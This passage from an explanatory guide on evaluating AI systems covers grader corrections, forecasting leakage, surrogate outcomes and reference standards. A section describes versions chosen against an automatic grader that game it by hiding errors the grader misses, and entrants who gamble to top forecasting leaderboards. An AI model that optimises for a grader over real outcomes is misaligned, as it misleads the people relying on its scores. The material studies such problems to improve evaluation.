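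Li then compared 20 pairs of related agents, mostly successive versions. The graders' raw estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Small values of *J* also magnify sampling noise, so changes in the graders' behaviour don't account for all of this error. The SWE-bench Verified tests used as the reference also reject some correct code, so some of the "false acceptances" may be good fixes. But reusing the older version's error rates also increased the error on a set of web tasks that human experts had judged, from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

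### Which method to use, and when people alone are cheaper

When people can mark a random sample of the system's current outputs, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is usually the best choice. Rogan and Gladen's correction is mainly useful for old labels from the same system when the mix of right and wrong answers has changed. It requires a grader with a high *J* and evidence that the grader's error rates haven't changed. To compare two systems, the evaluator should have people mark both systems' answers to the same random sample of tasks, then apply the tuned method to the differences in score. If people can't label new outputs and the old labels come from another model, it is safer to report the grader's raw scores, labelled as such, than to present a corrected figure as accuracy.

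These methods are worth using only if they save enough human labelling to justify the cost of the grader. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels the Rogan and Gladen correction needs to match the precision of having people mark a random sample. On MMLU-Pro, the correction needed fewer labels in only six of 56 pairings in which one model graded another's answers. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, it saved none. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as marking answers directly. The calculation assumes unlimited grader verdicts and an ideal split of labels, so real savings would be smaller.

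The tuned method can save labels with a weaker grader, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction can reduce the number of human labels by more than half if the grader is no more accurate than the system it marks. They found even smaller savings in practice. The strongest systems are the most likely to face this limit because no stronger model is available to grade them.

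Later experiments support this. *The RAT* (2026) added up to 5,000 automatic verdicts to 200 human ones, and found that a grader that accepted many wrong answers couldn't replace even a modest amount of human marking. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, adding graders' verdicts to workers' labels gave wider intervals than the labels alone at every sample size tested. Automatic verdicts help particularly little when comparing versions of an agent, because the versions succeed and fail on many of the same tasks. Li estimates that with human labels on 80 tasks, the graders would narrow the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%.

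An evaluator can use the calibration sample to estimate how many human labels the grader saves. In the example with 1,200 outputs, people would need to mark about 297 without the grader to match the tuned method's interval, so the grader saves 97 labels. If the grader costs $0.10 an output, marking all 1,200 costs $120, and using it saves money when a human label costs more than about $1.24. With experts at $20 a label, the team saves about $1,820. At $1 a label, having people mark the extra 97 outputs would be cheaper.

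## Scoring before the outcome is known

Human labels can correct an automatic grader only if people already know which outputs are right. Nobody can yet label a forecast of next year's inflation, or a prognosis for a patient who came in this morning, as right or wrong. An evaluator can wait for the outcome, or test the AI on past events while hiding what happened. The evaluator can also score a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the one that matters, or give a provisional grade and revise it later.

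### How long to wait

An evaluator who waits is using follow-up as the reference standard, and has to decide how long it should last. Cancer screening raises the same question. Researchers can't take a biopsy from everyone with a clear result, so they count any cancer that doctors diagnose within a fixed period after the test, called the accuracy assessment interval, as one the test should have found. If the interval is too short, some of the cancers that the test missed have not yet been diagnosed, and the test looks more sensitive than it is. If it is too long, it includes cancers that began after the test, which are wrongly counted as misses.

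*Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test*, a study of bowel-cancer screening around Florence, shows how much the length of follow-up affects measured sensitivity. Screening found 65 cancers. Six more were found within a year of a negative test, giving a sensitivity of 65 out of 71, or about 92%. Within two years the total found after a negative test was 16, which lowered sensitivity to 65 out of 81, or about 80%. Some of the ten extra cancers were probably detectable on the day of the test and others may have grown since, but follow-up can't distinguish between them.

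The Florence researchers preferred to compare the number of cancers that appear after a negative test with the number expected in the general population. This method gave 82.9% after one year and 71.5% after two. The simple calculation gives a higher figure because screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would have caused no symptoms for years, and the calculation counts all of them as successes for the test.

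The interval also affects how many false alarms are counted. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* ran AI on old mammograms and counted cancers found at screening or before the next screening, up to 24 months later, the usual interval where women have a mammogram every two years. But a breast cancer can be present long before anyone diagnoses it, and nobody had called women back because of the AI's warnings. A correct early warning could therefore count as a false alarm. The researchers repeated the analysis with cancers found at the next screening round or up to seven years later.

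A long period without reported problems is also weak evidence if nobody was checking for them. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* counted a woman as free of cancer only if she had another mammogram at least 1,035 days after the first and no malignancy in between. Software evaluators rarely require a similar follow-up check. The absence of bug reports doesn't show that a piece of code is sound if nobody has run it for a year.

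For the AI code reviewer in the earlier sections, the team could look at how long past faults took to surface and set a window that covers most of them. The team should choose the window before seeing any scores, and could publish results for two or three window lengths to show whether the ranking of systems depends on the choice.

### How the AMIE study settled on final diagnoses

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and lists possible diagnoses. At a primary care clinic in Boston, patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on the most reasonable final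 diagnosis. AMIE's list contained that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). The match was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and at the top for 55.

Eight weeks is long enough for laboratory results and most referrals, though not for a disease that develops slowly. The bigger difficulty is that a diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis for only 46 of the 98 patients. The other 52 had a presumptive diagnosis, which often meant that the doctor had named a likely cause and the complaint had cleared up. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this is a less robust standard.

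The doctors had also received AMIE's list before the appointment. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had been able to read it, the doctor answered that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Suppose AMIE suggested a viral infection, the doctor agreed and ordered no tests, and the patient recovered. The chart would list "viral infection", and the internists would have little reason to write anything else. Hiding AMIE's output from them couldn't prevent this, because the doctor had already put its suggestion in the chart.

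AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for presumptive diagnoses than for those confirmed by a test. AMIE's influence on the presumptive diagnoses could explain this, but so could easier cases, since common complaints are simple to diagnose and likely to clear up without tests. The 46 tested patients are the better group for measuring diagnostic accuracy, although AMIE may also have influenced who got tested.

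### The questions that resolve first

Scoring forecasts too early introduces its own bias. Evaluators usually measure forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) across all questions. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions of the form "will this happen within 12 months?", and 300 of the events happen, evenly spread over the year. After three months, 75 questions have resolved, all of them "yes", because no question can resolve "no" until the year is over. On those 75 questions, a forecaster who always says 90% has a Brier score of 0.01, and one who always says 30% has 0.49 (lower is better). At the end of the year, their scores on all 1,000 questions are 0.57 and 0.21.

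| When and how the evaluator scores | Always 90% | Always 30% | Always 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3, resolved questions only | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Month 11, resolved questions only | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Month 3, open questions counted as "no" | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Closing date, all questions | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Scores are as wrong in month 11 as in month three, because no question has resolved "no" yet. Counting open questions as "no" reverses the bias and gives the top score to the forecaster who always says 5%. The evaluator also can't fill in the open questions with the methods for missing verdicts, because those methods would have no resolved "no" to learn from.

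The remedy is to group questions into cohorts that open and close on the same dates, and to score a cohort only when it closes. If an event happens in month two of a 12-month cohort, the evaluator records it but doesn't score the question until month 12. A team that needs results sooner can ask a separate set of questions about the next three months and score them all in month three. These questions measure short-range forecasting, though, and a system that is good at it may be worse at forecasting a year ahead.

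### Leaks in past questions

Researchers who can't wait a year for an outcome often ask a model about past events and tell it to reason as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways answers leak into such tests.

When a benchmark includes only questions that have already resolved, a question's deadline can reveal its answer. If a time traveller from 2035 already knows whether humans will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a "no" would not be certain until 2040. One dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset's questions, and at least 10% of another's, had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could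 by now have confirmed any possible answer.

If a model scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on the 3.8% whose answers it can deduce, its average score falls by about 0.008, which can matter because differences between leading models are often not much larger.

Writing questions from old news articles leaks answers in another way, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One generated question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by picking up on patterns like this.

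Search engines also leak later information, even when the researcher restricts results to earlier dates. Sites update their pages without changing the publication date, and sidebars show current headlines. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got articles about American politics, although that date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

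El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-restricted searches return later information. For each of 393 resolved questions, they collected about 100 pages from Google searches restricted to dates before the question opened, and had a language model rate how much the pages revealed. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. In one case, a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

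They then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages its Brier score was 0.242, no better than without pages, and with pages containing major leaks it improved to 0.108. This difference overstates the harm from leaks in ordinary use, because they had picked questions with at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that a search would also return. The same language model rated the leaks and made the forecasts.

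### What the model remembers

The outcome may also be in a model's training data. Developers publish a training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues treat it as a guideline. When they told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Biden and Xi in mid-November. This may have been a guess, since a possible visit was already in the news. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work well, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The paper proposes breaking the model's reasoning into separate claims, checking the date of each, and regenerating the forecast from the claims that pass.

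A small leak can improve a Brier score disproportionately. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) assumes that a leak pulls the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If the leak closes a fraction *w* of the distance, the error shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its original size and the Brier score to (1 − *w*)² of its original value. Suppose a model would have forecast 40% without the leak for an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

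The usual check for a leak is to see whether a model scores better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the world as it was near their cutoff, so their scores can fall on later questions even without a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this decline from a leak, however many questions the evaluator uses.

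Evaluators therefore need a comparison to separate leakage from stale knowledge. They can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since knowledge should go stale gradually while memorised answers stop at once. They can also use a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the tested model's error is 0.13 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.19 on later ones, while the second model's error rises from 0.17 to 0.20. Staleness explains 0.03 of the tested model's rise. The other 0.03 is the estimated leak, so the corrected error on the earlier questions is 0.16. This correction works only if the second model's knowledge goes stale at a similar rate. If the second model is weak and has little current knowledge to lose, evaluators will overestimate the leak. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that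 would have been suspect under the usual check.

### Whether careful filtering is enough

The best case for using past questions comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system that searches the web repeatedly and combines ten forecasts per question. Its developers had a language model flag search responses that contained information from after the forecast date, and estimated that about 1.65% of all search results did. The system's Brier score was 0.1159. It rose only to 0.1161 when they removed the flagged responses, and to 0.1166 when they replaced the forecast with 50% for questions with five or more flags. They concluded that leaks hardly affected the result.

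Their published audit suggests a rate slightly higher than 1.65%. Nine of the 421 responses that the checking model had passed (2.1%) contained a leak, as did 16 of the 81 it had flagged (19.8%), so the combined rate must be at least 2.1%. The two figures may not be comparable, however, because the 1.65% may count individual results instead of whole responses. The filter doesn't remove the nine leaking responses that the model missed, so the first of the two tests can't measure what they contributed.

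A rate per search result is also hard to compare with El Lahib and colleagues' rates per question. If a system reads 50 results for each question and 1.65% of them leak independently, 56% of the questions would be affected. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower that share. Even so, the 50% test is fairly reassuring, because it assumes no skill on the questions with the most flags and still barely changes the score.

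The developers also ran the system on markets that were still open, so the outcomes could not have leaked. On the 64 that closed within days, it scored 0.100, against 0.111 for the market price, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without web search it scored 0.361, much worse than forecasting 50% every time. Some of these markets may have closed early because the event happened, so early-resolution bias could affect this comparison.

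Freezing the evidence is safer than filtering it. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 15 million web pages saved for them. AI agents can search only those pages, so different agents forecast the same questions from the same evidence. The benchmark can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. The best single agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131, compared with 0.143 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.151 for GPT-5.4.

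But frozen pages don't stop a model from recalling later events from its training data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025. A benchmark like this is therefore useful for only a limited time unless its owners keep adding new questions.

### Writing and resolving questions automatically

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language models do this work. AI agents with web access used 2,500 news articles and company analyses to draft 14,073 questions about events before the end of 2025. Other agents rejected questions that were ambiguous, hard to resolve or too easy, which left 1,499. In January 2026, after every question had closed, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went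 to a fourth agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Of the final answers, 29% were "yes", almost the same share as in the invented example above.

A human forecaster then carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions and found four mistakes. Two answers were the wrong way round, and two questions had no valid answer because the source they named hadn't published the data.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
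|---|---|---|
| Questions that should have been cancelled | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Questions the agents resolved wrongly | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The agents' weakness was that they almost never cancelled a question. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically cancelled about 8% of them. On their own, the three Gemini agents would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed that source. Unanimous agreement among three copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that a question was sound.

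A wrong resolution raises the Brier score most when the forecast was confident and correct. If a forecast is 25 percentage points from the true outcome, its score is 0.06, and reversing the outcome raises it to 0.56. With 2% of the answers reversed, as in the human check, the average score would rise by about 0.01, which is close to the gap between GPT-5 (0.149) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) on these questions. The errors affect both models, so they probably don't change the order, but they make the best forecasters look worse than they are.

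The human check took 13 minutes a question, or about 22 hours for the 100 questions checked. Checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours. Liptay and colleagues later built their benchmark from the same questions but dropped 82, including some that were ambiguous or risky to resolve.

### Live results and the claim of parity

ForecastBench avoids leaks by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the rest come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. A system isn't listed on the main ranking until 50 days after it enters, so its first scores there mostly reflect short-range forecasts.

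In summer 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also among the first to rank above them on the market questions. Tests of whether the systems were as accurate as the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The tests therefore didn't find a difference, but this doesn't establish that the accuracy is equal. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

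The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares the systems with a fixed human baseline rather than with people who are still forecasting. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, agrees that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster adds that with new systems entering every two weeks, some will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. If 20 systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters, about ten would rank higher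 by luck.

The baseline also depends heavily on a small number of questions. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scoring code, the superforecasters' score gives equal weight to a group of 57 resolved market questions and a group of 521 database questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a database question.

Entrants can also gamble. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks one candidate in an evenly matched election and answers every related question as if that candidate had won. This forecaster does disastrously half the time but otherwise beats an honest forecaster who hedged, so the gamble makes sense for someone who only wants to come first.

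Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. These comparisons are more trustworthy than those across different questions because they need no adjustment for difficulty. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professionals outscored a team of the best bots in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of those leads could have been due to chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in a more recent round, two bots narrowly outscored one of the professionals.

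### When a surrogate is good enough

Doctors learned from bad experiences to distrust surrogate outcomes. For example, patients with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. When researchers finally ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

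In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for using a surrogate to compare treatments. The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome that matters, so that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict that outcome. For AI systems, this means that two systems with the same surrogate score should do equally well on the final outcome. Reviewers' ratings of research proposals failed that test in Si and colleagues' study, where AI ideas lost their lead once people carried them out.

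Market prices are a popular substitute for the outcomes of open questions. AIA Forecaster's developers scored its forecasts on 1,750 open markets by their squared distance from the market price, and got 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on prices instead of outcomes because a single outcome is a noisy training signal. For example, when a die lands on six, a model that correctly gave that result a one-in-six chance scores worse than a model that gave it a higher chance.

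If the price *m* is the true probability, a forecast *p* has an expected Brier score of

expected score = (*p* − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The second part is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasts by their distance from the price gives the right order with much less noise. But suppose the market price is 60% when the true probability is 80%. A forecaster who says 80% has a squared distance of 0.04 from the price, while one who copies the price has a distance of zero. Scored against outcomes, the first forecaster would do better, with an average squared error of 0.16 compared with 0.20 for the copier. Scoring against prices can therefore show that a forecaster is worse than the market, but not that it is better. Levy's best small model came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, which shows that it had learned to imitate the market, but not whether it would predict events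 better.

Consistency is another surrogate that evaluators can measure immediately. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. If a model gives 70% to an event and 60% to its opposite, at least one of the forecasts is off by 15 points or more, whatever happens. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues reported that more consistent forecasting models tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

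That correlation is useful for comparing systems until someone tunes them for consistency, after which it no longer holds. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of improving the forecasts of a system built on GPT-5.1.

| Adjustment to the forecasts | Brier score | Reduction in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | |
| Average of ten runs | 0.142 | 42–53% |
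| Move to the nearest consistent set of numbers | 0.147 | 100% |
| Language model with no special training | 0.158 | 100% |
| Yuan and colleagues' trained model | 0.138 | 83–86% |

Two of the methods removed every contradiction. One made the forecasts somewhat more accurate, and the other made them less accurate. The most accurate method left some contradictions. An evaluator who ranked the methods by consistency would have put the least accurate one in joint first place. Inconsistency proves that a forecaster is making mistakes, but a consistent forecaster may be making them too. For example, a forecaster that gives every event and its opposite a 50% chance never contradicts itself on those pairs.

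A grader's score becomes a surrogate in the same way when developers use it to choose between versions of a system. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) warn in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that this favours versions whose errors the grader overlooks. In an experiment they describe, a new prompt cut unsafe overconfidence, as scored by the grader, by 24.7 points, but also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They want a separate comparison of the old and new versions, by assessors who don't know the grader's scores, on cases not used during development.

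Developers can use any surrogate for daily decisions, as long as someone regularly checks it against real outcomes on a cohort that the developers didn't tune on. If surrogate scores keep improving but real outcomes don't, the surrogate is no longer a reliable guide to those outcomes.

### Provisional grades for unsolved questions

Some tasks have no date by which the answer will be known. UQ, the August 2025 benchmark of 500 unsolved Stack Exchange questions from the first section, handles this by giving provisional grades. Nie and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions. Rules based on age, views and votes cut these to 33,916. Language models then selected 7,685 that seemed clear, difficult and possible to settle objectively, and people picked the final 500.

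Language models, which Nie and colleagues call validators, first check an answer's facts and logic. They sometimes repeat their judgement several times, and they combine their verdicts, for instance by requiring them to be unanimous. Nie and colleagues accept that these verdicts are often wrong. Answers that pass go to a public website, where experts can review them. When people have verified an answer, the site marks the question as resolved and credits the model that gave the answer.

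The best model's 15% is therefore the share of its answers that reached the second stage, about 75 out of 500. Suppose reviewers have finished checking 20 of those 75, confirming eight and refuting 12. The resulting 40% may be a biased estimate of the share of all 75 that are correct. Reviewers can often refute an answer by finding a single error, but they have to check every step to confirm one. If they review all 75 at once, the refutations will tend to arrive first, as the "yes" answers did in the forecasting example, and the 40% will be too low. Starting with the answers that look most promising would instead bias the estimate upward.

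At that point, the organisers should report eight answers confirmed, 12 refuted and 55 pending, with the date. The number of correct answers among the 75 is between eight and 63. To narrow this range quickly, the organisers could pick 20 answers at random and have reviewers finish all of them, however long the hard ones take. The sample should also include a few of the 425 rejected answers, because the validators may have rejected some correct ones.

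Experts can also grade the reasoning behind a forecast without waiting for the outcome. A single outcome can be misleading anyway. Events forecast at 20% should happen one time in five, so a 20% forecast can be excellent even when the event happens. Liptay and colleagues asked experienced forecasters to examine 130 of the Opus agent's worst results. The forecasters judged most of the forecasts to be of high quality and found significant reasoning errors in only 24. In one, the agent gave a 72% chance of a long university strike in Nigeria because a union leader had promised there would be no going back, although the union had said at the same press conference that it would meet later to decide.

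### Predictions that change the outcome

Waiting for the outcome sometimes gives the wrong answer because people acted on the prediction and changed what happened. Suppose a hospital's AI warns doctors about patients who are likely to deteriorate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The AI flags 80 of these and 90 others, so its sensitivity is 0.80. Doctors treat every flagged patient, which prevents some of the deterioration.

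| Deterioration prevented after an alarm | Patients who deteriorate after an alarm | Patients who deteriorate without an alarm | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Half | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Nine in ten | 8 | 20 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| All | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The alarm scores worse the more harm it prevents. A hospital that retrained the AI on these records would also train it to predict that the patients it used to flag are safe. Software teams create the same problem when they fix every change that an AI reviewer flags and then score the reviewer by counting bug reports.

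Predictions can also make themselves come true. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients die and the model looks more accurate. In the AMIE study, the system's suggestion could become the recorded diagnosis if the doctor adopted it. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys forecasting systems built on language models and lists this kind of feedback among the problems that still need better methods.

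In a silent trial, the AI runs on real patients but nobody treating them sees its predictions. Doctors act as they would have without it, and the evaluator gets the first row of the table. A silent version of the AMIE study would have given doctors the list only after they had recorded their own diagnosis and finished the work-up. A silent trial measures accuracy under existing care, but it can't show whether the warnings help anyone, because nobody acts on them. It also becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence that the warnings save lives.

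Randomised use can measure both the alarm's accuracy and its effect on patients. For each patient who triggers an alarm, a computer decides at random whether the doctor sees it. With 170 alarms, 85 are shown and 85 hidden. If treatment prevents half of the deterioration, about 20 patients deteriorate in the shown group and 40 in the hidden group. In the hidden group, the alarm is right 47% of the time. Doubling the 40 cases to cover both groups gives 80 flagged patients who would have deteriorated if no alarms had been shown. The AI missed another 20, so its sensitivity is again 0.80. Showing the alarm reduces the risk from 47% to 24%, a fall of 24 points with a 95% interval from about 10 to 37.

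If a trial shows doctors the alarms for some patients and hides them for others, the doctors may become more watchful with all their patients, which would make the two groups too similar. Randomising whole wards avoids most of this but requires many more patients. A hospital unwilling to hide urgent alarms could randomise only the borderline ones, where it is least clear that an alarm does more good than harm, but the result would apply only to patients near the alarm threshold.

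## When the AI may be better than its reference

Outcomes take time, so evaluators often have experts judge an AI's outputs instead of waiting. This works while the experts are clearly better than the AI. Once the AI is about as good as they are, some of its apparent errors will be cases where it was right and the experts were wrong.

Suppose an AI code reviewer and a panel of programmers examine the same 1,000 changes. The AI flags 240, the panel flags 180, and both flag 120 of the same changes. If the panel's verdicts are the reference standard, the AI has a sensitivity of 120 out of 180, or 0.67, and a positive predictive value of 120 out of 240, or 0.50. The 120 changes that only the AI flagged count as false alarms, even if they all contain real faults. No AI could outscore the panel, because the panel scores 100% against its own verdicts.

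A better answer key reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A perfect reviewer scored only 0.82 for sensitivity against the faulty key in the section on audits. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the problem as especially serious when the new device is supposed to be a large improvement on the existing standard, as developers now claim some AI systems are.

### The fair umpire

*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) suggests a way to compare two tests when there is no perfect test to judge them by. Researchers compare the consequences of using each test instead of estimating its accuracy. They focus on the cases where the tests disagree and settle them with a "fair umpire", a third source of evidence. This could be what later happens to the patient, how the patient responds to treatment, exposure to a known cause of the disease,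 or another test. The umpire can be wrong sometimes, as long as it can tell disease from health to some extent and doesn't favour either test.

Troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle, provides an example. A study by Mills and colleagues, summarised by IrishHealthPro, examined what would happen if doctors lowered the troponin level at which they diagnose a heart attack. Among patients with levels between the lower threshold and the old one, 13% had died or returned to hospital with another heart attack within a year, compared with 3% of those below the lower threshold. Judged by the old threshold, all the extra positives would be false alarms, but the outcomes suggest that many were real warnings. These outcomes don't show that treating the patients would help, and the lower threshold would increase heart attack diagnoses by 47%.

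The umpire can also show that the old test measured the wrong thing. Walter and colleagues studied 1,896 patients with suspected stable angina to see whether a troponin test could rule out poor blood flow to the heart. Their reference standard was a stress scan, plus an examination of the arteries in 405 patients. The troponin test failed because no threshold gave both a sensitivity and a negative predictive value of at least 90%.

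Bell, Semsarian and Doust (2020), in *Why we might not need to stress about ruling out inducible myocardial ischemia*, reinterpret those results by judging both tests against deaths. Death rates differed more between patients with high and low troponin than between patients with positive and negative scans, so the blood test may be the better guide to a patient's prospects. Bell and colleagues also cite randomised trials in which widening narrowed arteries with a catheter didn't prevent heart attacks in stable patients. If finding a narrowed artery seldom leads to useful treatment, a test that misses some narrowed arteries may not be much worse. However, they don't recommend replacing the scan with the blood test.

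Some outcomes would have been unfair to use. The scan was good at predicting which patients would have a procedure to restore blood flow, but the doctors who decided on those procedures knew the scan results, so counting the procedures would have favoured the scan. The same bias arises in software if a team fixes whatever its senior programmers flag and then treats the fixes as proof that the programmers were right.

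Medicine has no agreed procedure for replacing a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues screened 5,396 studies for *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* and found only 13 that addressed the question. They used these to draw up a possible sequence of steps: state what the reference is for, show that the current one is flawed, compare the candidates, and ask whether a switch would improve patients' care. Six of the 13 studies had set up a new reference for a particular condition, and five of those combined several tests instead of choosing a single one.

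### Comparing the AI with the panel

To apply this to the code reviewers, suppose independent engineers examine all 300 changes that the AI or the panel flagged. They try to make each change fail, without knowing who flagged it. For now, we assume they are always right.

| | Changes | Faulty | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged by the AI only | 120 | 60 | 60 |
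| Flagged by the panel only | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged by neither | 700 | unknown | unknown |

The AI found 160 faults and the panel 120. Each sensitivity is the number found divided by the total number of faults, *D*, which nobody knows. But *D* cancels when we divide one sensitivity by the other:

relative sensitivity = (160/*D*) / (120/*D*) = 160/120 = 1.33

The AI therefore finds 1.33 times as many faults as the panel (95% interval about 1.17 to 1.51). It also raised 80 false alarms to the panel's 60, so its relative false-alarm rate is 1.33 (interval 1.00 to 1.77).

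Neither absolute sensitivity is known, because the 700 changes that nobody flagged may contain any number of faults.

| Faults missed by both | AI's sensitivity | Panel's sensitivity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 140 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1.33 |

Pepe compares this to a case-control study, in which researchers recruit people with and without a disease. The researchers can estimate how much a habit such as smoking multiplies the risk of the disease, but not the risk itself, because they chose how many sick people to include.

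The overlap between the AI's findings and the panel's can be used to estimate how many faults both missed, but the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The AI caught 100 of the panel's 120 faults, or five in six. If it caught five in six of all faults, there would be 192 in total and both reviewers would have missed 12. This assumes that a fault the panel missed is no harder for the AI than any other, but subtle faults are probably hard for both.

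Screening researchers use this design when they can't give everyone the definitive test. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests When Complete Disease Verification Is Not Feasible* calls it the paired screen-positive design, and gives the example of comparing two tests for cervical cancer, where taking a biopsy from every woman would be unethical. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests when individuals negative on both tests are not verified* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) recommends reporting the trade-off as extra false positives per extra true positive. Here the AI finds 40 more faults than the panel and raises 20 more false alarms, which is one extra false alarm for every two extra faults.

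That ratio applies only to this set of changes. In a project of the same size with a quarter as many faults, and with the same error rates, the AI would find only ten more faults but still raise at least 20 more false alarms. That is at least two extra false alarms for each extra fault found, instead of one for every two.

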